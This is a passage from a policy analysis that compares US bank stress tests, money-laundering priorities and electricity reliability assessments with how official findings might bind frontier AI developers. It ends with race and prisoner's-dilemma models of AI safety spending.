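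Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders, who bought shares or let the bank keep past profits. The bank can lend this money like any other, but it does not have to pay shareholders back, so losses reduce capital before they reach depositors. Banks usually find borrowed money cheaper, so a higher capital requirement raises their costs.

### The 2009 test

By the autumn of 2008, investors could not tell how much the largest American banks would lose on mortgages, and many banks could not give a credible estimate. Michael Barr, now a Federal Reserve governor, recalls in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) that investors assumed the worst. He was at the Treasury when it announced in February 2009 that supervisors would test the 19 largest banks.

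Supervisors wrote one scenario that matched the consensus forecast and another with a deeper, longer recession. Each bank estimated its losses and income to the end of 2010, and official teams checked the figures and made their own estimates. According to GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), a review by Congress's audit office, a bank needed enough capital to finish the worse scenario with core capital of at least 6 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. It also had to finish with common equity, the capital that absorbs losses first, of at least 4 per cent of that total.

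On 7 May supervisors published the result for each bank. Ten of the 19 were short of capital, by a combined $74.6 billion. Those ten had until 8 June to submit a plan and until 9 November to raise the capital. The Treasury offered public money to any bank that could not find private investors.

No bank took money from the programme the Treasury had set up for this purpose. Nine of the ten met the deadline. The exception, a car-finance company called GMAC (now Ally), received $3.8 billion in December from a public programme for the car industry. Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley raised more than $16 billion between them the day after the results came out, although GAO notes that they may have used some of it to repay earlier public support.

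Common equity at the ten banks rose by more than $77 billion, according to the Federal Reserve (2009). They issued $39 billion in new shares and similar securities, and gained $9 billion by selling businesses and assets. Another $23 billion, about 30 per cent of the increase, came from converting preferred shares into common shares. The conversion made the banks safer, because common shareholders absorb losses earlier, but it brought in no new money. An AI developer could similarly report more safety investment by moving existing projects into its safety department, but without the same gain in safety.

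The bank stress tests are much stronger evidence that an official finding can change a firm's resources than anything available for AI. Each bank that fell short learned how much capital it lacked, filed a plan to raise it, and had a deadline by which outsiders could check whether it had. Recovering markets and the public money in reserve also helped. Some observers told GAO that publishing such results without a public backstop could cause runs on weak banks, so supervisors might have been less candid if the Treasury had not provided one.

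The banks also faced the same scenario at the same time, which Federal Reserve chairman Bernanke (2009) called unprecedented in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*. The burden still differed, since nine banks did not have to raise any capital, but those that did could see that their rivals had taken the same test.

### From a scenario to a requirement

Congress made regular testing a legal duty in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The yearly cycle normally has four steps:

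1. **Scenario.** The Federal Reserve invents a severe recession. In the 2026 version, which the Federal Reserve (2026) applied to 32 banks, unemployment rises to 10 per cent, house prices fall by about 30 per cent and commercial property loses 39 per cent of its value.
2. **Projected losses.** Federal Reserve models use data from the banks to estimate two years of losses and income. Losses in 2026 exceeded $708 billion, but the banks' combined capital ratio fell by only 1.6 percentage points, the Federal Reserve (2026) reported, partly because income absorbs losses too.
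3. **Published result.** The Federal Reserve names each bank and shows how far its capital would fall.
4. **Capital requirement.** It announces each bank's new requirement in August, and the requirement takes effect on 1 October.

Until 2020 the Federal Reserve could respond to a poor result by objecting to a bank's plan to pay dividends or buy back shares. It could also object if it thought the bank planned its capital badly. Banks called this second judgement subjective, and the Federal Reserve replaced both objections with a number called the stress capital buffer:

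buffer = (starting capital ratio − lowest ratio in the severe scenario) + one year of planned dividends

All three amounts are percentages of risk-weighted assets, and the buffer cannot be lower than 2.5 per cent. Suppose a bank has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets and a capital ratio of 12.0 per cent, which falls to 8.6 per cent in the test. It plans dividends worth 0.6 per cent:

- fall in the ratio: 12.0% − 8.6% = 3.4%
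- buffer: 3.4% + 0.6% = 4.0%
- in money: 4.0% × $500 billion = $20 billion

The buffer is added to a 4.5 per cent minimum that applies to every large bank, and the most important banks also face a surcharge (American Banker, *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*). Without a surcharge, this bank would need 8.5 per cent, or $42.5 billion. It has $60 billion, which is $17.5 billion more than required.

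If the next test found riskier loans and the ratio fell to 8.1 per cent instead, the buffer would rise to 4.5 per cent, raising the capital requirement by $2.5 billion. The increase would apply even if the bank's managers disagreed with the estimate. If capital drops below the required level, limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses apply automatically, so shareholders and executives have reason to prevent a shortfall.

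The 2.5 per cent floor on the buffer weakens the link between test results and capital requirements for safer banks. If a bank's projected fall in capital and its dividends add up to 1.5 per cent, it must still hold a 2.5 per cent buffer. If a new test raised the total to 2 per cent, the bank's requirement would stay the same.

### Effects on capital and lending

Large banks' common equity has risen from roughly 5 per cent of risk-weighted assets during the financial crisis to 12 per cent or more. Barr says stress tests contributed directly to this rise and to better risk management. But regulators also tightened the ordinary capital rules after the crisis, so the tests cannot account for the whole increase. The 2009 figures are better evidence because they match specific shortfalls to specific amounts of capital raised by a fixed date.

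*Lending Implications of U.S. Bank Stress Tests* (Acharya, Berger and Roman, 2018) compared corporate loans from tested banks with loans from other banks. The tested banks reduced their lending, especially to riskier borrowers. This is evidence against the worry that banks would take more risk because passing an official test made a government rescue seem more likely.

*Stress Tests and Small Business Lending* (Cortés, Demyanyk and colleagues, 2020) found that the banks most affected by the tests moved small-business credit from riskier local markets to safer ones and charged more for small loans. Total credit did not fall, apparently because smaller banks took over some of the lending. The tests therefore changed how the largest banks lent, but part of the risk probably moved to lenders outside the programme.

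Both studies have to separate the effect of the tests from everything else that changed for large banks after the crisis, including other new rules. But both found effects in the same direction, and they show that a capital requirement can influence which customers a firm chooses as well as how it funds itself.

### How banks gamed the test

A bank can lower its requirement by becoming safer or by looking safer in the test scenario. In the late 2010s some banks bought "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The hedges were cheap because investors thought such a recession was very unlikely. Barr says they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars.

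The hedges would have given little protection in a real downturn, because the contracts were short and a bank would have had to renew them at prohibitive prices once a recession had begun. The formula alone would have rewarded the practice. Supervisors eventually dealt with it through ordinary examinations, where they could ask how a hedge would work in reality.

Banks complained that the Federal Reserve kept its models secret and that their requirements changed unpredictably from year to year. In 2009, some had objected that supervisors demanded full documentation from them without fully explaining their own methods for estimating losses. Banks can ask the Federal Reserve to reconsider their buffers, and Morgan Stanley got a recalculation by doing so (Federal Reserve, 2026). But they cannot easily contest an estimate without seeing the equations behind it.

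In December 2024 banking trade associations sued the Federal Reserve. They argued that the tests' models and scenarios helped set a legal requirement, so the public should be able to comment on them before they were used, as it can on other rules. The Federal Reserve had already announced that month that it would change the tests.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, the Federal Reserve proposed averaging each bank's results over two years, and in October it proposed disclosing its models and scenarios for comment. In February 2026, it froze the existing buffers until 2027 so it could correct its models before using them again. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* because he wanted the new buffers to reflect banks' latest risks.

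The 2026 test therefore went ahead without changing any bank's buffer. According to 鲍's Chinese news report, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, the large banks all passed and then announced record payouts to shareholders. For a year, even the clearest example of a binding assessment had no automatic consequence.

The Federal Reserve Board adopted the changes by 6 votes to 1 on 30 September (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The public will be able to comment each year on the scenarios and any important model changes. Averaging starts in 2028. With averaging, if the bank in the example had a 4.0 per cent buffer one year and its next result implied 5.0 per cent, its requirement would rise only to 4.5 per cent, or $22.5 billion instead of $25 billion. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially altering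 the total.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued that changes to the stress test would end an "opaque and unnecessarily unpredictable framework" (quoted in Schroeder, 2026, *Fed's Bowman says changes to bank stress test coming soon*). A bank that knows how supervisors calculate its losses can plan further ahead, and outsiders may find mistakes in the models. To address the worry about gaming, supervisors have promised to watch for changes in banks' portfolios and act where needed, according to a statement quoted by GARP (2026), an association of risk managers.

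Barr cast the only dissenting vote. He compares full disclosure to "handing out the questions to the test in advance", and expects banks to shift into assets whose losses the models underestimate. If many banks chose the same assets, one mistake in a model could weaken them all at once. He also fears that public comments would push the models toward lower loss estimates, because a bank gains by pointing out where a model overstates its losses and has no reason to mention where it understates them.

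Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, also objects that the models may fall behind new risks if every important change needs public comment. Before 2008, supervisors' stress tests of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had become formulaic in this way and missed the growing danger. He warned that the new tests might give "illusory comfort".

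Barr would instead separate the test from the capital requirement. General rules would set buffers high enough to keep total capital unchanged, and the Federal Reserve would use stress tests to look for weaknesses. Supervisors could then vary the scenarios freely, and the legal argument for publishing them in advance would disappear. Requirements would fit individual banks less closely, so Barr would let the Federal Reserve set a special requirement in exceptional cases.

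A serious objection to copying the American design is that when more money depends on a test result, firms push harder to see and challenge the test, and it becomes easier to prepare for. The secret hacking benchmark in Executive Order 14409 has drawn few such demands, probably because a bad result doesn't cost developers any money.

Comment periods also make the data older. The October 2025 proposal moved the date of the bank data from the end of December to the end of September, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), a law firm. A requirement that takes effect on 1 October would then rest on data a year old. This may be tolerable for a bank, since many of its loans last for years. But if the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold in that year. Averaging two annual results would make the problem worse, because the average of 1 and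 8 is 4.5, little more than half the current level.

### What the same design would need for AI developers

To copy the bank test, a government would need a fixed list of firms, legal power over them, an agreed measure of loss and a resource that offsets the loss. For frontier AI developers, the list and the legal power exist in part, but there is no agreed measure of loss and no resource that offsets it.

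Choosing which developers to test is the easiest part. The Federal Reserve selects large banks by size, and lawmakers have already used computing power, revenue and spending to pick out the largest AI developers. Keeping untested developers out of the market is harder, because a developer abroad can release a model for anyone to download. The study of small-business loans suggests that customers turned away by a tested developer could go to an untested one. A small bank can usually do only limited damage to the financial system, but a small developer with a highly capable model might do as much harm as a large one.

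The legal power exists in the EU but not in Britain or the United States, although the AI Security Act would give the US government such a power. Money-laundering control and electricity planning both use official assessments that are not backed by such a power.

A measure of loss from AI is much further away. Bank supervisors estimate losses in dollars and can compare them with what happens. GAO did this for 2009, using half of the two-year losses estimated under the worse scenario. Tested banks lost 1.9 per cent on ordinary mortgages, well below the estimated 3.5 to 4.25 per cent, but 10.1 per cent on credit cards, slightly above the estimated 9 to 10 per cent. In several categories, GMAC lost more in one year than supervisors had projected for two. Such comparisons let supervisors see where their models need work.

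Tests of AI models produce other kinds of numbers, such as the share of cyber tasks completed or the time an expert needs to defeat a safeguard. To turn a result like AISI's on novices and virus-recovery procedures into an expected loss, an assessor would have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, what share would succeed and how much damage each success would cause. If the plausible range for each of these runs from some value to ten times that value, the range for the loss spans a factor of 1,000:

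10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000

The same test result could then imply an expected loss of $1 billion or $1 trillion. Catastrophic attacks using AI are also too rare for anyone to check the estimate against past cases, whereas banks and their supervisors have data from many recessions.

No resource offsets AI risk the way capital offsets a bank's losses. A dollar of capital covers a dollar of loss, whatever caused it, but ten more safety researchers may solve a problem or spend a year on an approach that fails. Requiring a minimum safety budget would also encourage companies to relabel existing work as safety work.

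For AI developers, the closest equivalent to bank capital would be money set aside for victims, or liability insurance. Either could pay for moderate harm, and an insurer would have a reason to charge careless developers more. But neither would stop an attack, and probably no company's reserves would cover a disaster that killed many people.

A regulator could avoid having to put a price on every risk by requiring a test result instead of a budget. For example, it could forbid the release of a model unless its biological safeguards withstood seven hours of expert attack, as the better-defended model in AISI's comparison did. A developer whose safeguards failed after ten minutes would have to spend whatever it took to reach seven hours. A poor result would still automatically require a response.

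A developer that knew the attacks in advance could game the rule, as banks could game the stress test, by blocking those attacks and little else. To prevent this, testers would have to keep changing their methods and hide some of them. A developer that failed could then object, as the banks did in court, that it had to meet a legal requirement it was not allowed to see.

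## Money-laundering priorities and electricity reliability reports: findings with and without a duty to respond

Large American banks normally have to meet the capital requirement that a stress test produces. They also receive an official list of the main money-laundering threats, but for more than five years no rule required them to use it. Similarly, power companies must obey technical standards for the grid, but the body that enforces those standards cannot make anyone act on its yearly warnings of power shortages.

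### A list that banks did not have to use

Money laundering means making the proceeds of crime look like legitimate income. The Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to run programmes to detect and report it. These programmes must include written controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent testing. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 required the Treasury to publish national priorities for this work. It also required supervisors to examine whether each bank had reviewed the priorities and, where appropriate, built them into its programme.

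The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) published the first anti-money-laundering priorities on 30 June 2021. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, lists eight: corruption, cybercrime, terrorist financing, fraud, transnational criminal organisations, drug trafficking, human trafficking and smuggling, and the financing of weapons proliferation (OCC, 2021). FinCEN did not rank them. The list is broad enough that a bank could fairly say it was already working on most of it.

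On the same day, regulators told banks in a joint statement, posted by the credit-union regulator NCUA, that they did not have to change their programmes until final rules took effect, although they "may wish to start considering" how they would do so. The Federal Reserve was slightly firmer in its own letter, telling banks that they should start preparing.

The Act gave FinCEN 180 days, until 27 December 2021, to write the rules. FinCEN did not propose a rule on banks' programmes until July 2024. Mondaq's *FinCEN Proposes Fundamental Reform Of AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) reports that FinCEN withdrew that proposal in April 2026 and issued another. FinCEN took comments until 9 June. On 10 September an advertisement for American Banker's webinar *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026) still offered advice on preparing before a final rule came out. In November FinCEN issued a separate proposal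 on the checks banks make on their customers (FDIC, 2026).

The Act also requires the Treasury to update the priorities at least every four years, so the first list was due for revision by June 2025, before any bank had to use it. The FRONTIER Act would set the same 180-day deadline for its AI requirements, and FinCEN's record is a reason not to rely on that deadline.

Outsiders can see little of what banks did in the meantime, because examiners' reports are confidential and banks do not normally publish their spending on each type of crime. If a bank did assign more investigators to human trafficking, it might have been responding to a prosecution or to its own data rather than to the priorities. Regulators invited banks to prepare by assessing the risks in their products, customers and locations, which a few employees could do without a larger budget.

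Waiting was also sensible, because a bank that had rebuilt its programme around the 2024 proposal would have had to check that work against a different text less than two years later.

### What the 2026 proposal would require

Under the new proposal, a bank would have to review the priorities and include them in its risk assessment where appropriate. FinCEN has warned that a superficial review will not be enough, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). It expects a bank to judge how relevant each priority is to its business and explain why some do not matter. A small rural bank could probably dismiss proliferation financing in a paragraph, but a bank that finances international trade could not.

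Mondaq reports that a bank could also fail materially under the proposal if it repeatedly did not carry out its controls because it lacked the resources. According to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*, banks would have to direct more attention and resources to higher-risk customers and activities than to lower-risk ones, and independent testers would check whether the programme had adequate resources. As with the EU's code of practice for AI, the required amount would depend on the risk, and the rule would set no minimum budget.

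A bank could comply without spending more. Suppose it has 60 investigators, half of whom review alerts about low-risk customers. If it moved 15 of those 30 to human trafficking cases, the official priorities would have changed its plan and how it uses its staff, but it would still have 60 investigators. FinCEN wants this kind of shift. FinCEN (2026) describes the aim as effectiveness in fighting illicit finance "rather than mere technical compliance", and the reform is also meant to remove unnecessary burdens. An analyst who looked only at total compliance spending could miss the effect, or even see spending fall.

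### The British duty to take account of risks

British firms have had a duty of this kind since June 2017, when the current Money Laundering Regulations took effect. The Treasury and the Home Office assess the risks to the whole country, most recently in July 2025. Each supervisor considers their assessment when studying its own sector, and passes useful information on to firms. Every firm must consider that information in a written assessment of its own risks, and have controls to manage the risks it finds.

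A British bank therefore cannot lawfully ignore what its supervisor sends, but it can consider the information and conclude that little needs to change. The duty's effect depends largely on how closely the supervisor reads the bank's reasoning. In May 2021, almost four years after the duty took effect, the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises banks for this purpose, told retail banks that many of their risk assessments were poor and lacked detail about the risks they faced, which meant those assessments were not good enough to guide spending.

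The national assessment's effect on banks' budgets is hard to isolate, because the regulations require customer checks and monitoring regardless of its findings. Large fines for ordinary failures also give banks a strong reason to spend more on monitoring, with or without a national assessment. In December 2021 a court fined NatWest about £265 million, under earlier regulations, for failing to properly monitor one business customer.

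### How the grid assessment works

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a nonprofit that writes and enforces technical rules for the high-voltage grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees it in the United States. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2005, also requires NERC to assess periodically whether the grid is reliable and adequate. An adequate grid has enough power stations and transmission lines to meet demand.

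Congress gave NERC no power to correct a shortage. Section 215, as printed in the U.S. Code, does not allow NERC or FERC "to order the construction of additional generation or transmission capacity" or to enforce standards for adequacy.

NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026), published in January, covers 23 areas of the United States, Canada and northern Mexico over ten years. It uses forecasts that the industry submitted in July 2025. Simulations estimate how often demand would exceed supply and how much electricity customers would go without. NERC rates an area as high risk if either result exceeds a fixed limit, or if the area misses a target set by its regulator or grid operator.

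The results for 2029 were well above the limits at two of the largest American grid operators, MISO, which covers much of the Midwest and part of the South, and PJM, which covers much of the mid-Atlantic region and part of the Midwest:

| Simulated result for 2029 | High-risk limit | MISO | PJM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours in the year when demand exceeds supply | 2.4 | 6.61 | 9.97 |
| Unmet demand, per million units of electricity | 20 | 42.39 | 65.50 |

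NERC concluded that 13 of the 23 areas face problems supplying enough electricity to meet demand within ten years. It expected peak summer demand to grow by 224 gigawatts over the decade, up from 132 gigawatts in the previous year's forecast (a large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt). New data centres, for AI and other digital services, account for most of the expected growth.

NERC's seasonal reports have been less alarming. Its summer assessment in May 2026 found enough power for normal peak demand everywhere, and the number of regions with elevated risk fell from six to three, according to National Law Review's *The Power Grid Passed Its Report Card. But Read the Fine Print* (2026). The latest warning, in November, was that parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England could run short in extreme weather this coming winter because of limits on pipelines and transmission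 lines, according to Walton's *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements* (2026). These reports cover only the season ahead, so they do not contradict the forecast for 2029. Analysts cited in Larson's *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question* (2026) call the better summer outlook a reprieve and expect pressure from data centres to return by 2030.

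The size of the long-term problem is disputed. The consultancy Grid Strategies agrees that the margin between supply and demand is shrinking, but argues that a fuller count of generation, imports and demand would probably show less risk than NERC reports. NERC acknowledges that PJM and the Texas operator, ERCOT, revised their demand forecasts too late for it to use, and that some large projects have slowed down or not appeared. If NERC's assessment automatically required someone to build a power station, the companies paying for it would probably challenge these forecasts as hard as banks challenged the stress-test models.

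### From a warning to a power station

NERC addresses most of its recommendations to planners, market operators and regulators. It asks them to speed up new power stations, manage the closure of old ones and simplify permits. Its president, Robb (2026), repeated the warning in testimony in March. Whether the recommendations lead to spending depends on organisations with their own powers and duties.

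State planning is the most direct route for NERC's findings to influence supply in regions where utilities own their power stations. A utility forecasts demand, proposes how to meet it and asks state regulators to let it recover the cost from customers. The regulators can use NERC's findings as evidence, but they can also prefer the utility's figures or decide that a project is too expensive. NERC notes that utilities and regulators in the MISO region already have a statutory duty to keep the supply reliable. The assessment can therefore influence people who must act on a shortage, even though no law requires them to act on the assessment itself.

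Some regions also use a capacity market. The grid operator works out how much capacity it will need in a future year, and owners of power stations bid to be available. When capacity is scarce, the price rises. Consider an invented 1,000-megawatt plant:

- at $100 per megawatt per day: 1,000 × $100 × 365 = $36.5 million a year
- at $300 per megawatt per day: 1,000 × $300 × 365 = $109.5 million a year

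The extra $73 million a year might lead the owner to keep an old plant open or a rival to build a new one. The operator calculates the need from its own forecast and reserve target, so NERC's rating does not set the price. But NERC and the operator rely on much the same data, and a public warning can make high prices easier to defend to politicians and customers.

In 2025 FERC also approved programmes that let three grid operators, MISO, PJM and the Southwest Power Pool, give faster connections to new plants that would relieve expected shortages. MISO's programme should add more than 20 gigawatts of summer capacity by 2030. NERC left these projects out of its simulations because the approval came too late, but says they would eliminate MISO's projected shortfall if they came online as planned. PJM's programme attracted proposals for 11 gigawatts, although many projects in the region still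 face local opposition, slow permits, supply problems or difficulty raising money.

Texas legislators created funds to speed up the construction of new power stations. They also let the grid operator, ERCOT, cut power to new large users, such as data centres, to prevent an emergency. An assessment can therefore lead to lower demand as well as more supply.

New York's operator has a more formal procedure. If it formally declares a reliability need, its planning rules require it to seek proposals from developers, and the responsible transmission company must offer a backup solution. The operator reported in November that the state would be about 225 megawatts short in 2033 and 1,850 megawatts short by 2036 (Walton, 2026, *New York state is short electric resources beginning 2033*), which leaves about seven years to act before the projected shortage begins.

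### Emergency orders by the Energy Department

The Energy Department can act much faster. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets it order a plant to keep running in an emergency. The department used this power more than 40 times between May 2025 and May 2026, National Law Review reports, and by April had delayed the retirement of at least 4.4 gigawatts of coal capacity. The orders usually last 90 days and the department often renews them, so there are fewer plants than orders.

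The J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan is an unusually clear case of an official finding helping to justify a binding order. In May 2025, the Department of Energy ordered the plant to stay open, citing NERC's warning about electricity reliability in the MISO region that summer. NERC could not have compelled the owner to keep the plant open.

The finding may not have caused the order. The administration wanted to keep coal plants open anyway, and an official warning gave it a useful argument. Opponents have challenged the orders, and the department has told a court that an emergency does not have to be imminent, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability*. If courts accept that view, a forecast of a shortage several years away might be enough to justify an order.

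The orders also do little to encourage long-term investment. They keep existing plants available for a few more months, and a developer deciding whether to build a new plant may be unsure how long it would have to compete with them. NERC did not count these plants in its summer forecast because it treated them as an extra reserve.

### Standards that power companies must obey

NERC has much more authority over how companies run and protect the existing grid. Under section 215, every user, owner and operator of the high-voltage system must comply with NERC's reliability standards. These include rules for cybersecurity, operating existing equipment and designing planned additions, but they cannot require a company to build new capacity.

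A finding becomes a standard when NERC drafts one and FERC approves it. FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular problem, but it must send back an unsatisfactory draft rather than rewrite it. Once a standard takes effect, NERC and six regional bodies audit companies and can impose penalties, which FERC reviews. A penalty must reflect how serious the violation was and what the company did to fix it.

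NERC's winter assessments had warned about cold weather before, but an investigation led to a rule with penalties. In February 2021, power stations froze across Texas and millions of people lost electricity. FERC and NERC staff investigated and recommended mandatory protection against freezing. NERC then wrote a standard that requires owners to prepare their generating units for extreme local temperatures, and FERC approved it in February 2023. An owner whose unit lacks the necessary insulation or heating must plan to add it or justify an exception.

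The largest change came after an accident, as it did at OpenAI in 2026. The standard makes the response depend less on memory, because owners have to keep their equipment ready after public attention has moved on. It also applies to companies whose plants never froze.

NERC can act faster by issuing an alert than by writing a permanent standard. Utility Dive reports that NERC used a Level 3 alert, the most serious type, to mandate action on data centres that suddenly stop drawing power, which can destabilise the grid.

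### What the duty added and what else could explain it

American banks had no duty to respond to the money-laundering priorities, so supervisors had no agreed basis for telling a bank that it had neglected them. In Britain, firms did have a duty to respond, which gave supervisors such a basis, but firms could meet much of the duty by writing a document, and many of the documents were weak. This suggests that a duty to consider a finding mainly affects what a company writes. It could affect spending if supervisors also check whether the company has enough staff and equipment to manage the risks it describes, as FinCEN now proposes.

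NERC's standards go further than its adequacy reports because they set out what companies must do and let officials check the result. But the legal duty may not explain the whole difference. Companies might comply more readily with the standards simply because insulating pipes costs far less than building a power station and an engineer can inspect the work within months.

Investment in new capacity has causes other than NERC's warnings. The North American grid gained more than 58 gigawatts of generation between the summer of 2025 and May 2026. Most of those projects must have been under way before NERC published its long-term assessment in January, because power stations and large solar farms take years to plan and build. Earlier assessments may have encouraged some of them. But data centres were also a prospective source of new revenue, and grid operators had seen the same demand forecasts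 before NERC compiled them.

Cost recovery is another important explanation. Another part of the U.S. Code requires FERC to let transmission companies recover all prudent costs of complying with mandatory reliability standards. State regulators also often let utilities recover the cost of approved power stations, plus a return for shareholders. A utility in this position may welcome an official warning because it supports the utility's request to build something that customers will pay for.

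Independent power producers offer a way to test this explanation. They must also follow the cold-weather standard, but they sell electricity at market prices, with no guarantee that customers will cover the cost of compliance. If they protected their plants as thoroughly as regulated utilities did, the legal duty would seem more important. If they did much less, or closed plants to avoid the expense, cost recovery would. AI developers are more like the independent producers, since no regulator sets their prices to cover the cost of safeguards.

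## Why competition can block a response to a shared finding

An AI developer that cannot be sure it will recover the cost of a safeguard has to consider what its rivals will do, so all the developers may believe an official finding and still not change their safety spending.

This argument has four premises:

1. A safeguard costs the developer money and delays its models.
2. Rivals win some of its business while it waits.
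3. An accident at one developer harms the others too, because customers lose trust in AI or governments restrict everyone.
4. No developer can make its rivals adopt the safeguard.

A developer that acts alone bears the whole burden, but its rivals share the benefit. An official finding can convince everyone that an accident is more likely than they thought, but it does not change who bears that burden. Experts already largely agree that a dangerous result calls for a response. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal to link pauses to test results, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent thought developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

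### A worked example

Suppose two developers are deciding whether to add a safeguard that costs 10. If only one adds it, that developer loses 15 in business to the other. Each developer without the safeguard creates a probability p of an accident that costs each of them 60. These numbers are illustrative.

| This developer | Its rival | Result for this developer at p = 10% | Result at p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
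| Acts | Acts | −10 | −10 |
| Does not act | Acts | +9 | −3 |
| Acts | Does not act | −31 | −43 |
| Does not act | Does not act | −12 | −36 |

A developer that acts alone at p = 10%, for example, pays for the safeguard, loses business and still bears the risk from its rival:

−10 − 15 − (0.10 × 60) = −31

Each developer does better by not acting, whatever its rival does. Neither therefore acts, and each ends up with −12 if p is 10 per cent or −36 if p is 30 per cent, although each would have had −10 if both had acted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If a national assessment raised the best estimate of p from 10 to 30 per cent, each developer would expect three times the loss, but neither would change its decision.

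Acting alone costs a developer 25 and reduces its own expected loss by 60p. A rule that binds both costs it only 10 and reduces its expected loss by 120p:

- acts alone if 60p > 25, so p must exceed about 42%
- accepts a common rule if 120p > 10, so p must exceed about 8%

If a finding raised the estimate from 5 to 30 per cent, both developers would switch from opposing a rule to supporting one, but neither would change its safety spending on its own. A finding of 50 per cent would lead each to act without a rule. With five developers instead of two, a rule for all of them becomes worthwhile at about 3 per cent, but a developer still would not act alone until the estimate reached 42 per cent.

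Neither threshold includes harm to the public. If an accident also cost the public 600, each safeguard would prevent expected losses of 720p, so it would be worth its cost once p exceeded about 1.4 per cent. Lawmakers who required only what developers would accept could therefore set the standard too low.

### What race models imply for publication

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and it chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its chance of causing a disaster is 1 minus its safety level.

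Teams value their own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, capability matters more than cutting corners on safety.

The model compares three situations, which differ in what the teams know about capabilities. Its formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams, assuming that each makes its best reply to the other:

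| µ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest throughout, because a team that cannot tell whether it is ahead has less reason to take risks. When both teams' capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a team that leads by 0.8 runs a 20 per cent risk of disaster, while one that leads by 0.1 runs a 90 per cent risk. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger, but note that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when µ and enmity are low, as in the second row.

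Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the race, so the team with the higher score no longer wins for certain. Their model concerns two states, and its main new quantity is decisiveness, m, which measures how much a small lead improves the chance of winning:

chance that the leader wins = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead))

Publishing capabilities can show two rivals that they are far apart, in which case they compete less, or that they are close, in which case they cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that publication is safer than each side knowing only its own capability, unless the race is highly decisive. They measure decisiveness by m, which sets how much a lead improves the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, the leader wins 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6 and 99 per cent if m is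 50. In one of their simulations, publication becomes the more dangerous option when m rises above 6.

The Cold War illustrates both dangers. American officials overestimated the Soviet missile programme in the late 1950s and rushed to catch up. By 1961, when they learned of the mistake, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. In the space race, by contrast, the public launch of Sputnik showed that the two sides were close, and President Eisenhower sped up a satellite programme he had treated as a low priority. These cases show how the mechanism could work, but they do not test the model, because they were chosen to fit it.

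In both models, "information" means what rivals know about each other's capability, not what they know about the hazard. National assessments usually contain both kinds. Developers would learn about a hazard from an AISI report that experts can defeat a safeguard in ten minutes, and they would learn who is ahead from a table of scores. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that expected safety stays the same or rises as the average harm that states attribute to a disaster increases. The models therefore give a reason to be careful with close rankings but no reason to hide evidence of harm.

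AISI's cyber results put GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview less than three percentage points apart. Publishing such a close ranking probably did little to intensify the race, since developers already publish their own scores. Keeping results secret also has a risk. A developer that sees only its own result on the NSA's classified benchmark may wrongly conclude that it is behind, as American officials once wrongly believed the United States was behind in missiles.

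The race models may exaggerate the pressure on AI companies, which release new systems every few months and can all earn money at once. But if AI took over most AI research, a small lead could grow quickly, and the race would become more decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that risk rises when the eventual loser can cause a disaster. That assumption fits AI better than one in which only the winner can cause a disaster, because any developer can have an accident during internal testing.

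### How far the premises hold

Companies have some reasons of their own to pay for safety, and each one lowers the probability at which a developer in the example would act alone:

| Change to the example | Acts alone once p exceeds |
|---|---|
| No change | 42% |
| The safeguard also improves the product, by a value of 5 | 33% |
| Customers who prefer safer models cut the lost business from 15 to 5 | 25% |
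| A developer without the safeguard must pay 40 in damages for its own accident | 25% |
| All three changes | 10% |

A reader's reply in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests that developers will need some safety for their systems to work at all. This argument is convincing for some risks. A bank that buys AI agents wants them to follow instructions, so work on making them do so helps sales. But the bank would probably never notice a filter that blocks help with biological weapons, and might object if the filter made the model slower.

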